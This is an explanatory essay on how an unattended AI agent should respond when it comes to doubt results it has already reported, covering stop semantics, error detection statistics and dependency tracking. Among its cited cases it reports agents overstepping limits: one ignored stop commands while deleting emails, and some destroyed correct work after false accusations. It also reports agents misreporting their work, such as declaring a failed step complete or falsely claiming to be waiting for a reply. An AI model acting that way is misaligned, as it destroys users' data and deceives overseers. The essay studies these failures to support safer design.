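# Whether an Autonomous Agent Should Stop or Continue When It Comes to Doubt Results It Has Already Reported

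## An unattended agent that doubts its own earlier results

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, reads the output and chooses what to do next. Some agents now run unattended for hours or days, and on long jobs they often deliver results as they go instead of all at the end. An agent can therefore find an inconsistent figure in the middle of the night that casts doubt on work it delivered hours earlier, when nobody is awake to ask. Engineers who build reliable computers, and professions that issue test results and certificates, faced the same problem long before language models existed.

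A *late finding* is evidence that an agent encounters after reporting results and that suggests some of them may be wrong. A *reported result* is an output that people or other systems can already see and use. *Pending work* is the part of the task that the agent has not yet done, or has done but not reported.

Long unattended runs are already routine at some companies. According to Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, the marketing agency Monks leaves coding agents to work for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch. Its chief AI officer, Wesley ter Haar, says they have done so without making mistakes, though some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the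 software that runs a trained model.

### Three decisions

An agent that doubts results it has already reported has three decisions to make, which people tend to merge into the single question of whether it should stop. It has to decide whether to continue the pending work, pause part of it, or pause all of it. It has to decide whether to leave the reported results alone, mark them as doubtful, or withdraw them. And it has to decide whom to tell, since the people using the results and the people with authority over the job may be different.

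Whether to keep working and whether to warn people are separate decisions. An agent might continue with the parts of the job that the late finding does not affect and immediately warn everyone who received the earlier results. Or it might shut down at the first sign of trouble and leave behind hundreds of doubtful records without warning anyone. The shutdown may well do more harm, even though it looks more careful.

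ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, has a clause on "nonconforming work", meaning work that departs from the laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Section 7.10 “Nonconforming Work” & Section 8.6 “Improvement”* (Kramer, 2021) reproduces the clause, which requires a procedure for halting work or withholding reports according to the level of risk, analysing the impact on previous results and, where necessary, notifying the customer and recalling work. The procedure must also specify who may authorise the laboratory to resume work. This last requirement is easy to forget when designing an agent, but if nobody is named to end a stop, it can last much longer than intended.

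### What a stop leaves in place

Stopping affects only the pending work. If an agent stops after reporting several hundred results, they all stay where it put them. The spreadsheet still shows the figures, and the software that reads it at nine in the morning will still do so. Stopping can even make matters worse, because the doubt may be recorded only in the agent's own working notes, and once the agent has stopped it won't warn anyone.

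Even for pending work, "stop" needs a careful definition. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) is a study of harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and runs its tools. It requires that once the harness accepts a stop, no new tool call starts and the harness withdraws every open request for approval. The researchers tested their own harness by interrupting a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that the command had "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. An agent that relied on that message would wrongly conclude that the side effect had never happened.

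Effects outside the agent's own files are even harder to undo. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while trying out a booking system. When someone asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. In another of its cases, a director of alignment at Meta sent repeated stop commands from her phone to an agent that was deleting her Gmail inbox. The agent carried on until she reached her computer and killed the process, which saved the remaining emails, but more than 200 had already been permanently deleted.

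Restoring an earlier state of the work has the same limit. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen et al. (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The researchers point out that restoring the agent's state would not change the account name back.

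Agents that only gather and process information also have effects, because people and software act on what they report. Vanlightly's *Remediation* makes this point and lists questions for anyone building an agent, including whether anybody can retract bad data and whether the agent or something outside it should do the repairs. Vanlightly leans towards something outside it, because whatever confused the agent may also spoil its attempt at a repair. But an agent that can't be trusted to fix its results may still be able to tell someone that they need fixing.

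Control over the work also tends to lie in several places. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For example, a scheduled payment run pays whatever is in its file, even if the agent that wrote the file has stopped.

So the agent needs to know which of its results have reached their target. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four states of an action. An action is attempted once the agent has issued it, accepted once the receiving system has acknowledged it, committed when the change shows in the target itself, and verified when someone has also checked that change against what the task required. A total that the ledger software has accepted may not be in the ledger yet, in which case there may be nothing to withdraw.

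### Errors that surface late

Some errors are discovered late because they raise no signal when they happen. These are called *silent errors*. A crash, by contrast, halts the program, so the failure is obvious at once. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) study silent errors in supercomputers, where a pair of flipped bits can corrupt a number without interrupting the calculation. The corruption becomes apparent only when the program uses the bad data.

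Vanlightly retells an incident in which Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder. The command failed, but the agent proceeded as though it had worked and moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then checked its work by listing the old folder, found it empty as expected, and declared the step complete.

The time between an error and its discovery is the *detection delay*. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed agent runs back to where each went wrong. In the 88 runs that came from one public collection, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median delay before the visible failure was a further 67% of the run's length. However, a language model did the tracing, with no check of its agreement with humans. The scheme also treats the final wrong output or the end of the run as the visible failure, which by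 itself lengthens the delay. But Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

Often nobody can say how long the delay was. Kramer gives the example of a measuring instrument found to be out of tolerance at its regular calibration. Unless the laboratory checked it in between, the instrument could have drifted at any time since the previous calibration, so every measurement made since then is open to question.

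The same uncertainty weakens the standard remedy for crashes, which is to return to the last *checkpoint*, a saved state of the work, and carry on from there. After a silent error, the last checkpoint may already contain the error, so Aupy and colleagues call for keeping several. Even several may not be enough. According to *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), it is often impossible to know when a silent error occurred, and therefore which saved state, if any, is still good.

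An agent has less need to know when something went wrong if it knows what depended on it. A *dependency record* lists the inputs and earlier conclusions behind each result, so an agent that comes to doubt an input can look up which results relied on it. Xu and colleagues illustrate the need with an agent that keeps a business report up to date. The report's figures come from a workbook that draws on another workbook upstream, and charts and slides repeat those figures. When someone revises the upstream data after the agent has submitted the report, the agent has to work out which cited values are now out of date, and it can do so only by following those links.

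*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, calls for the same thing for payments and other outside effects. Each effect should link back to the records that justified it, so that if a record is later found to be bad, there is a limited list of effects to repair. Few systems seem ready to act on such a list, since only 27 of the 435 works the survey coded offer any way to roll an action back. The links themselves are a little more common. In *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026), a review of ten entries to the KDD Cup data-mining competition, six entries kept prepared evidence from one attempt to the next, and four of those also recorded where the evidence came from.

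### Full stop, partial stop and hold

A *full stop* ends all processing until someone decides what to do. A *partial stop* pauses only the work affected by the doubt and lets the rest continue. To *hold* a result is to keep anyone from using it until someone has checked it. An agent can hold an unreported result by not reporting it. To hold one it has already reported, it needs a way to block its use, such as a flag that prevents the payment software from acting on it.

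Drug regulation has had both full and partial stops for years. When a company applies to test a new drug in people, the US regulator, the FDA, can impose a clinical hold, which suspends all the studies under way or delays the start of all of them. It can also impose a partial clinical hold, which stops one study, or part of one, and lets the others proceed. A study on clinical hold may resume only after the FDA notifies the company that it can. The FDA's "hold" applies to activity, so the equivalent for an agent is to stop. Holding a result is more like a laboratory withholding a report.

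A partial stop is harder for the agent than a full one because the agent must identify which work the doubt affects, and it may be unable to do this without a dependency record. A full stop does not require this knowledge, which is much of its appeal, but it also halts sound work. Wang and colleagues remark that stopping can preserve safety but block completion. It can block completion even when the late finding is a *false alarm*, one that raises doubt about correct results.

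### The invoice run

Suppose an agent processes 1,200 invoices overnight, at a steady 100 an hour from 20:00, and reports each total as it goes. At 04:00, with 800 invoices reported, one total disagrees with a bank record. The agent suspects the exchange-rate table it loaded after invoice 300.

| Time | Invoices reported | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 0 | The run starts |
| 23:00 | 300 | The agent loads the exchange-rate table |
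| 04:00 | 800 | One total disagrees with a bank record |
| 08:00 | 1,200 | The run ends, if nothing interrupts it |
| 09:00 | | Payments go out |
| 10:00 | | Staff return |

Since it loaded the table, the agent has reported 500 invoices, 140 of them in foreign currency. Another 400 remain, 110 of them in foreign currency. Holding an invoice costs $5, and paying a wrong one costs $40.

The agent has 400 invoices left to process and has already reported results for 800. The payment run will use those results at 09:00 whatever the agent does about the other 400. If the agent messages the accounts staff at 04:00, they may not read it until 10:00, an hour after the money has moved. If the table was wrong from the moment the agent loaded it, the detection delay is already five hours. But a single mismatch does not prove that the table is wrong. The bank record could be at fault, or that one invoice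 could contain its own error, so the agent has to estimate how probable a bad table is before it compares the $5 with the $40.

The case is invented but plausible. *Staying on Task* (2026), a study of reliability on long jobs, opens with an accounts-payable agent working through 20,000 invoice lines, where one possible slip attaches every later decision to the wrong record. Exchange rates may be another weak spot. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six language models bundles of synthetic accounting documents, some with a planted contradiction. When a document used an exchange rate that conflicted with the official rate notice, the models flagged the conflict and identified its type in 72% of 60 attempts. When a foreign-currency settlement did not match the cash paid, they did so in 70%. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so current figures are probably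 better. However, the test required the models to report whether the documents contradicted each other, while the overnight agent only came across its mismatch in passing.

Companies have begun to hand this kind of work to agents. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* describes an agent from the software company Coupa that prepared 14 batches of payments, worth a total of $20.1 million, in its first five weeks. A person or a separate system must approve each release before any money moves. The invoice run has no such step, and its payments leave at 09:00, an hour before the staff who might have stopped them arrive.

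## How much weight a late finding deserves

The 04:00 mismatch in the invoice run may be a false alarm, so the agent needs to estimate roughly how likely the exchange-rate table is to be wrong before deciding what to do about hundreds of other invoices.

### One mismatch, then another

Bayes' rule gives that probability. It starts from a *prior*, the probability before the evidence came in, and adjusts it according to how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than the other. Suppose that 2% of the exchange-rate tables the agent loads are bad. A foreign-currency total disagrees with the bank 90% of the time if the table is bad and 5% of the time if it is good, since things like fees and typing errors also cause mismatches.

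Over 1,000 such nights, with one check on each, the table would be bad on 20, and the check would produce a mismatch on 18 of those. The table would be good on the other 980, but the check would still produce a mismatch on 49. The table would therefore be bad on 18 of the 67 nights with a mismatch, or about 27%. So after one mismatch the table is still probably fine, even though the check catches nine bad tables in ten. Good tables are so much more common that their occasional mismatches outnumber those from bad ones.

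The arithmetic for a second check is easier in odds. The prior odds of a bad table are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A mismatch is 18 times as common with a bad table as with a good one, so it multiplies the odds by 18. A match occurs with 10% of bad tables and 95% of good ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 0.105.

| What the agent has seen | Probability that the table is bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
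| One mismatch | 27% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 3.7% |
| Two mismatches | 87% |

Checking one more invoice therefore moves the agent from an inconclusive 27% to a fairly clear answer in either direction. About 72% of the time the second invoice will match, and the agent can treat the first mismatch as a probable one-off. The check's value in money depends on the costs of stopping and continuing.

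The result depends heavily on the prior, which an agent may have to guess. If only 0.2% of tables are bad, one mismatch raises the probability that this table is bad to 3.5%, and two raise it to 39%. If 10% are bad, one mismatch raises it to 67%. A log of how often past tables turned out to be wrong would help the agent more here than further thought.

Multiplying by 18 twice also assumes that nothing but the table links the two mismatches. If the bank's export file is faulty, every invoice checked against it may disagree, and ten mismatches would be little more evidence against the table than one. The agent should therefore choose a second check that could fail for different reasons. It could compare the table directly with a central bank's published rates, or check an invoice that it reported before 23:00, when it had not yet loaded the table. If that invoice also disagrees with the bank,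 the table is probably not the cause.

The agent also has to count the checks that found no error. Suppose it had compared three foreign-currency invoices with the bank since 23:00, and two matched. The probability of a bad table is then about 0.4%, lower than before it checked anything. An agent that counts only mismatches will be alarmed far too often.

### Many weak signs

Most signs of trouble are weaker than a disagreement with a bank. For example, small rounding differences might appear on 10% of converted totals with a good table and on 20% with a bad one. One such difference is almost no evidence of a bad table, but thirty in a night might be strong evidence. The standard way to add up this evidence is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The University of the Aegean's *SPC slides 7* explain that older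 control charts tested each observation alone and ignored recent history, which matters most when a shift is small but persistent.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the rule in its modern form:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁/p₀)), with an alarm as soon as Sₙ reaches a threshold h

Here p₁ is the probability of the latest observation if the fault is present, and p₀ is its probability if the fault is absent. A rounding difference adds ln(20/10), or 0.69, to the running sum, and an invoice without one subtracts 0.12. The sum never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of clean invoices would build up a large negative balance that evidence of a later fault would have to cancel before anyone noticed. The last time the sum stood at zero is also a reasonable estimate of when the fault began.

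A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives one common setting, with a threshold of 5 standard deviations and a discount of half a standard deviation on each observation. When nothing has changed, this setting produces a false alarm about once every 465 observations.

Every rule has to trade false alarms against delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden in 1971 fixed the average interval between false alarms and looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay. He showed that Page's rule is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's rule is exactly optimal at every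 false-alarm limit.

Itkin uses a simple limit on speed: the average delay in detecting a fault is at least about ln(γ)/D, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the average evidence each observation adds once the fault is present. For the rounding differences, D is only about 0.044. If the agent accepts one false alarm per 100 foreign-currency invoices, even the best rule needs an average of about 104 of them to notice a bad table. If it accepts one per 1,000, the best rule needs about 156. The agent handles about 28 foreign-currency invoices an hour, so a table that was bad from 23:00 would set off the alarm at about 02:45 with the first setting and 04:35 with the second. The first setting would also produce two or three false alarms on a normal night.

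For the bank check, D is about 2.4. About three checks would give the same protection as 156 weak signs, so a sensible agent might use the running sum only to decide when to make a bank check, and use the result of that check to decide whether anything is wrong.

Setting the threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms can delay the detection of real problems. *KAISEN* (2026) is a system that monitors clinical risk models for changes in how fairly they treat different groups of patients. In a small trial with six runs at each setting, raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations removed the false alarms but lengthened the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring windows. During that delay, a degraded model continues to score patients. The drift went undetected in two of the six runs at every setting.

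Real detectors also fall well short of the theoretical limit. Itkin applied the method to hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens after the hallucination began. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, but it had caught less than a third of cases at that point, and the delay was 56 to 66 tokens after accounting for the misses. Most of the shortfall came from the detector's scores, which captured less than a quarter of the available information. Detecting errors by monitoring an agent's own text will probably be slow too.

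### Agents that give way too easily

Language-model agents can give a doubt far more weight than it deserves, at least when the doubt is an accusation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work and is then told that the work caused a later problem. The tasks cover coding, web services, social media, files, server operations and financial transactions. The agent inherits finished work and supporting records in 172 of the tasks, and does and verifies the work itself in the other 193.

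The accusation is always false, but the agent cannot prove this because the deciding facts are in an outside system it cannot reach. It can see only the weaker evidence in its own workspace. The right response is to leave the work as it is and ask for the missing evidence.

The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of later events against whatever state the agent left behind. In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate for a fault, and the test afterwards attempts 60 encrypted connections. All of them succeed if the agent has left the certificate in place, and all fail if it has removed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that no replacement existed and that removal would disable encrypted access.

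Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. The share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Some models cited the evidence that supported the work and then acted against it. Others accepted the blame without properly using the evidence, then tried to fix work that was already correct.

| Model | Runs with damage | Share of those runs in which the agent had used the evidence fully | Share in which it accepted the blame without doing so |
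|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 59% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.2% | 16% | 73% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% | 11% | 75% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 60.0% | 2% | 95% |

In the remaining damaging runs the agent did neither. So the models that did best on the benchmark mostly failed to act on what they knew, while the weaker ones gave in earlier. General capability doesn't fully explain performance here, since GPT-5.6-Sol was among the newest models tested but behaved much like the weak ones. A language model judged the blame and the use of evidence, agreeing with experts on 85% and 88% of 60 audited runs respectively, so the last two columns are less certain than the damage rates. Newer models have come out since.

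The damage depended on where the accusation came from. When it was in a project file that the agent treated as standing instructions, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. In some tasks nobody accused the agent, but its own notes contained doubts about the earlier work, which is the closest the benchmark comes to a late finding. These doubts seem to be much less dangerous than a colleague's confident accusation. Across all models, agents damaged the work in 18% of the runs with only their own doubts, compared with 42% when somebody blamed them directly. The average share of later events that failed was 8.5%, compared with 37.8%.

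Having just verified the work did not make agents more likely to resist on the basis of evidence. They did so about 7 percentage points less often when they had done the work themselves than when they had inherited it, which Mao and colleagues describe as protecting fresh work less. This is a disadvantage for an agent reviewing its own output from the night.

In another task, a checkout service allowed 64 simultaneous connections because an earlier incident had shown demand near 60. A teammate insisted that a budget policy capped connections at eight, but nobody could produce the policy. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused to lower the limit without a source. The teammate then repeated the claim, this time naming a section of the policy. Sonnet reread the records and decided that another description of the policy was no substitute for the policy itself. Opus treated the repeated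 claim as new evidence, cut the limit to eight and rewrote the project's records to match.

The researchers tried three remedies on two of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, under four harnesses. Without any remedy, these agents damaged correct work in 42% of runs.

- An evidence rule in the agent's instructions required new, independently checkable evidence in the workspace before the agent undid any verified work. Damage fell to 13% of runs.
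- A gate in the harness blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 12%.
- A version of that gate that switched on only when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to use evidence brought damage down to 11%.

The evidence rule was best at stopping agents from accepting blame, and the gates were slightly better at preventing damage once agents had accepted it. But the last gate relied on signals from the benchmark, so it might work less well where agents show different signs of giving in.

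Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so it does not test warranted doubts. An agent that never altered finished work would do no damage in it and look ideal. The evidence rule could also preserve real errors. If an invoice total is wrong and the proof is in the bank's system, a rule that counts only evidence in the workspace would keep the wrong total in place. Mao and colleagues say their design could extend to true accusations, but they have not built that test. These results therefore cannot show how often agents fail by ignoring a warranted doubt.

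### Doubts about the reasoning itself

A late finding can be evidence about an invoice, such as a bank mismatch, or about the agent's own reasoning. For example, a reviewing program with an excellent record might warn that runs like tonight's usually contain errors, but be unable to identify one. Philosophers call evidence about whether someone's reasoning was sound *higher-order evidence*, and evidence that bears directly on the question *first-order evidence*. They have debated for about two decades whether higher-order evidence should make a person give up a conclusion they reached correctly.

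Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, introduces the debate with a case in which an agent examines a library's code and correctly concludes that the code has a security hole. A usually reliable evaluator then mistakenly warns that investigations of this kind are typically defective. The agent accepts this warning about its reasoning but still believes the hole exists. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

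Several philosophers, including Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz, hold that the warning defeats the belief's justification, so the agent should drop the belief. Their best argument is that someone allowed to keep the belief could reason that, since it is true, the warning must be misleading, and could dismiss every future warning in the same way. This is known as *bootstrapping*. To prevent it, Christensen proposes a principle of independence, which says that a person judging a challenge to a belief may not rely on the reasoning that produced the belief.

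Michael Titelbaum disagrees. He thinks nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so if the original reasoning was sound, the agent should reject the warning. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, among others, think the agent need not give up either belief. The code can still justify believing in the security hole while the warning justifies believing that the reasoning was poor.

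Titelbaum's advice is hard to follow because an agent usually can't tell when a warning is misleading. This difficulty supports the best defence of an automatic veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the agent's self-assessment rejects. If warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell the good ones from the bad, always accepting them is better than always resisting them. Lasonen-Aarnio makes the related point that a person who keeps a belief despite a credible warning shows a bad habit, even if the belief happens to be justified.

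Agolli accepts this defence for an agent that cannot tell sound conclusions from unsound ones, but argues that some AI agents might be able to. A model may have an internal signal, such as its confidence in an answer, that affects which conclusions it keeps but cannot be consulted when the model is asked to judge its own work. In one example, an evaluator issues 1,000 warnings, 900 of them correct. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses one, and giving up a conclusion scores nothing. An agent that gives up every conclusion it is warned about scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800. If the internal signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones, an agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound ones, and scores 50.

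By Bayes' rule, the warning leaves the odds that a conclusion is sound at 1 to 9, and the signal multiplies those odds by 19, which gives a 68% probability that it is sound. A veto ignores the signal's effect on the odds.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, which makes it right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. It still rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound, so adding a veto would lower the score from 50 to 37. The veto acts only where the agent and its self-assessment disagree, and a self-assessment that is right 92% of the time overall can be wrong more often than not in that small group.

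The example's arithmetic is correct, but it depends on sound and unsound conclusions having equal stakes. If the loss from keeping an unsound conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the gain from keeping a sound one, the veto gives the better result. In the invoice run, a wrong payment costs eight times as much as a hold.

The defender of the veto can also reply that nobody has yet found an agent of the kind the example needs. Agolli cites experiments in which a classifier reading a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked (0.85 against 0.74 on one test, where 0.5 is chance). But these experiments tested only whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Agolli says that no study has measured a signal of soundness, let alone shown that one guides an agent after a credible warning while remaining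 hidden from its self-assessment. Until a study does, giving way to a reliable warning looks like the better policy when money or safety depends on the conclusion.

The worry about bootstrapping supports the same conclusion. Agolli answers that an agent may trust its own persistence if someone has checked whether it was right when it persisted in the past. That is fair, but an unattended agent will seldom have such a record, and without one, its continued belief that it is right adds nothing to its original reasoning.

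There is more agreement about what the agent should do than about what it should believe. Agolli rejects the automatic veto but thinks a warning can be a decisive reason to mark a result as contested, have it verified or postpone an irreversible action. An agent that thinks there is a 27% chance that a table is bad can therefore still believe the table is probably fine, while telling the accounts staff that 140 totals depend on it.

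## Finding which earlier results are affected

The mismatch at 04:00 concerns one invoice, but the agent suspects a table that it used for many invoices. Before it can hold anything or warn anyone, it needs to work out the *scope of the doubt*, the set of results that would be wrong or unsupported if the late finding is right.

The agent first lists everything it used to produce the doubtful total, since any of these could be the cause. For each possible cause, it then finds the other results that depend on it. A misread invoice affects one total, a bad conversion table affects every total converted with it, and a faulty bank export may affect none.

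### Truth maintenance

Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) gave reasoning programs a way to run both searches, and he published a fuller account in 1979. In such a program, a problem solver draws conclusions, and a *truth maintenance system* stores each conclusion with its *justifications*, the statements from which the problem solver derived it. The program can follow these justifications backwards to find the assumptions behind a conclusion, or forwards from a failed assumption to find what to revise.

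Each statement in Doyle's system is either *in*, meaning that the program currently believes it, or *out*, as de Kleer explains in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). Out means only that the program has no valid reason to believe the statement, not that the statement is false. A justification has two lists, and it holds when everything on one list is in and everything on the other is out. A statement is in as long as at least one of its justifications holds. The "out" list lets a program hold beliefs by default. For example, "the table is sound" can rest on a justification whose "out" list contains "the table is faulty", so the program trusts the table until it has a reason not to.

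Take three results from the invoice run, and a subtotal that uses two of them:

| Result | Justifications |
|---|---|
| Total for invoice 210, in dollars | The invoice itself |
| Total for invoice 412, in euros | The invoice and the table |
| Total for invoice 655, in euros | The invoice and the table; or the invoice and a contract that fixes the dollar price |
| Subtotal for one supplier | The totals for 412 and 655 |

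If the agent concludes that the table is faulty, the system does the following:

1. It marks "the table is faulty" as in.
2. "The table is sound" loses its only justification and goes out.
3. The total for invoice 412 has no other justification, so it goes out too.
4. The total for invoice 655 loses one justification, but the contract still supports it, so it stays in.
5. The subtotal needs both totals, so it goes out.

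Invoice 210 has no link to the table, so the system never looks at it.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Suppose the agent had copied the total for invoice 412 into a ledger and later checked the total against the ledger. Each figure would then justify the other, and both would still seem supported without the table. The system therefore requires every chain of support to start outside the loop.

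### Keeping both possibilities open

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so the agent has to decide whether the table is faulty before it can see the consequences. With a 27% chance that the table is faulty, the agent would rather not decide yet.

De Kleer's version gives each statement a *label*, which lists the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. The label for invoice 412 contains one set, the invoice and the table. The label for invoice 655 contains two, one of which leaves out the table. A result survives the loss of the table if its label contains a set that doesn't include the table. The program can check this without withdrawing anything, so the agent can list the results that stand whether or not the table is good.

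A contradiction also affects fewer conclusions in de Kleer's system. Earlier systems had to remove a contradiction by giving up one of the assumptions behind it. De Kleer's records that those assumptions cannot all be true, and leaves alone every conclusion that does not rely on the whole set. De Kleer argued that programs had insisted on consistency mainly because it took so much work to find which conclusions a contradiction affected.

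Labels can become very large, though. With *n* assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, and a subtotal over ten totals, each with two independent sources of its own, can have 1,024 sets in its label. DeCoste (1991) worked on this problem, known as label explosion. Labeling a single invoice total would take little computation because it depends on only two or three things.

### Dependencies in ordinary language

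In both systems, the program itself supplies its justifications. A language-model agent reasons in prose and finds its evidence in emails, build logs and chat messages, so the links between its conclusions may never be recorded in a database.

Once the links exist, following them is easy. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted each message in a conversation into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising and revising, and ordinary code then updated a map of what each claim rested on. When someone withdraws a premise, the code can list exactly the claims that the map links to it. In a conversation of 2,000 turns, this took less than a microsecond. But if the language model fails to extract a link, the list will be too short, with no sign that claims are missing.

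*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that can trace which records a change affects when someone else supplies the links between them. The system gives each stored record one of four states: active, needing verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which stored record it replaces, and ordinary code passes the change along the links. If a hotel turns out to be sold out, the record that it had rooms becomes superseded, a claim based on that record needs verification, and a booking decision based on the claim becomes historical only.

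The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six stored records and one new piece of evidence. They asked three questions per case: one about the present, one that assumed the outdated fact was still true, and one about the past. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, compared with 29 for the best alternative. However, we can learn little about tracing from this result. The test data included the links, and every case had the same chain of two links, so PACMI's perfect score at finding affected records shows only that the code works. Turning off tracing raised the errors from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only six records per case, the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. Most of the gain came from a separate check for questions that assumed something out of date.

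### Recording the links at the time

Tether, from largely the same research group, has to find the links itself. It does this when the agent first reaches a conclusion, because the evidence is still in view and may be far back in the history by the time something fails.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using long simulated chats about publishing software and other items. In one, a software library passes an assistant's check, and a record shows that the library depends on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The assistant's memory correctly records that the library passed, and the message about the key did not mention the library.

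An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 844 of the 1,364 items (62%) that depended, directly or indirectly, on a failed item. The rate rose from 55% when the failed item was one link away to 71% when it was three or more links away. When the agent decided from memory alone, it published 199 of 318 items even though the records in front of it mentioned the failed item.

Tether stores each verdict with the exact versions of everything the verdict depended on. When the agent later reads its memory, the software changes any "passed" verdict to "not established" if something upstream has failed or has a newer version. The agent then published 4 of the 1,364 and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked every item each time. Withdrawing every old verdict after any failure was just as safe, but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

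These results depend heavily on when the links appear. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. In a smaller test, the dependency sometimes came in a separate session. In those cases, Tether published 9.4% of the items with an upstream failure when the dependency came before the check and 22.1% when it came afterwards. Where it had recorded the whole chain, it published 1 of 370 such items. Where a link was missing, it published 40 of 81, so an incomplete dependency record may protect some results well and leave others about as exposed as with no record. Tether did worse still when a weaker model recorded the links, publishing 30% in the main test. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should verify everything if it cannot tolerate a single failure.

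Tether also errs on the side of caution. It withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still good, because a newer version of something upstream had appeared. Neither Tether nor PACMI has an equivalent of Doyle's alternative justifications, so both would cast doubt on invoice 655 despite the contract.

### Working out the links afterwards

An agent without recorded links can try to infer them once something has changed. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in teams of five agents. One agent leaves, the other four change the shared work, and the first agent returns with its old memory. Some changes come with a clear statement that one record replaces another, but others don't. For example, a change of destination makes a saved train recommendation useless even if no later message mentions the train.

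TRACE compares the returning agent's memory with a log of what happened while it was away. A broad scan first picks out events that might have undermined each stored item, and a separate check then tests each pair to see whether the event did undermine the item. The remaining items must also be authorised, in date, relevant to the agent's task and traceable to a source. If they don't cover the agent's outstanding duties, TRACE blocks the return or makes the agent start afresh.

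In a test where the saved memory was sometimes still valid and sometimes out of date, TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the invalid, depending on the model. Starting every return with an empty memory discarded all the information, valid and invalid.

The test of unstated changes was harder. TRACE's overall accuracy was 52% with a Qwen model, compared with 30% for the best competing method. With Gemini it was 89% compared with 70%, and with DeepSeek 54% compared with 27%. With Qwen and DeepSeek, TRACE still passed the test for rejecting outdated information only about half the time. It also used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. In a smaller comparison, a system that reorganised its whole memory whenever it stored something new got 81% right, compared with 59% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. Where the replacements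 were explicit, TRACE gave no consistent benefit. An agent will probably be better at finding what a bad input affected if it recorded the links when it used the input.

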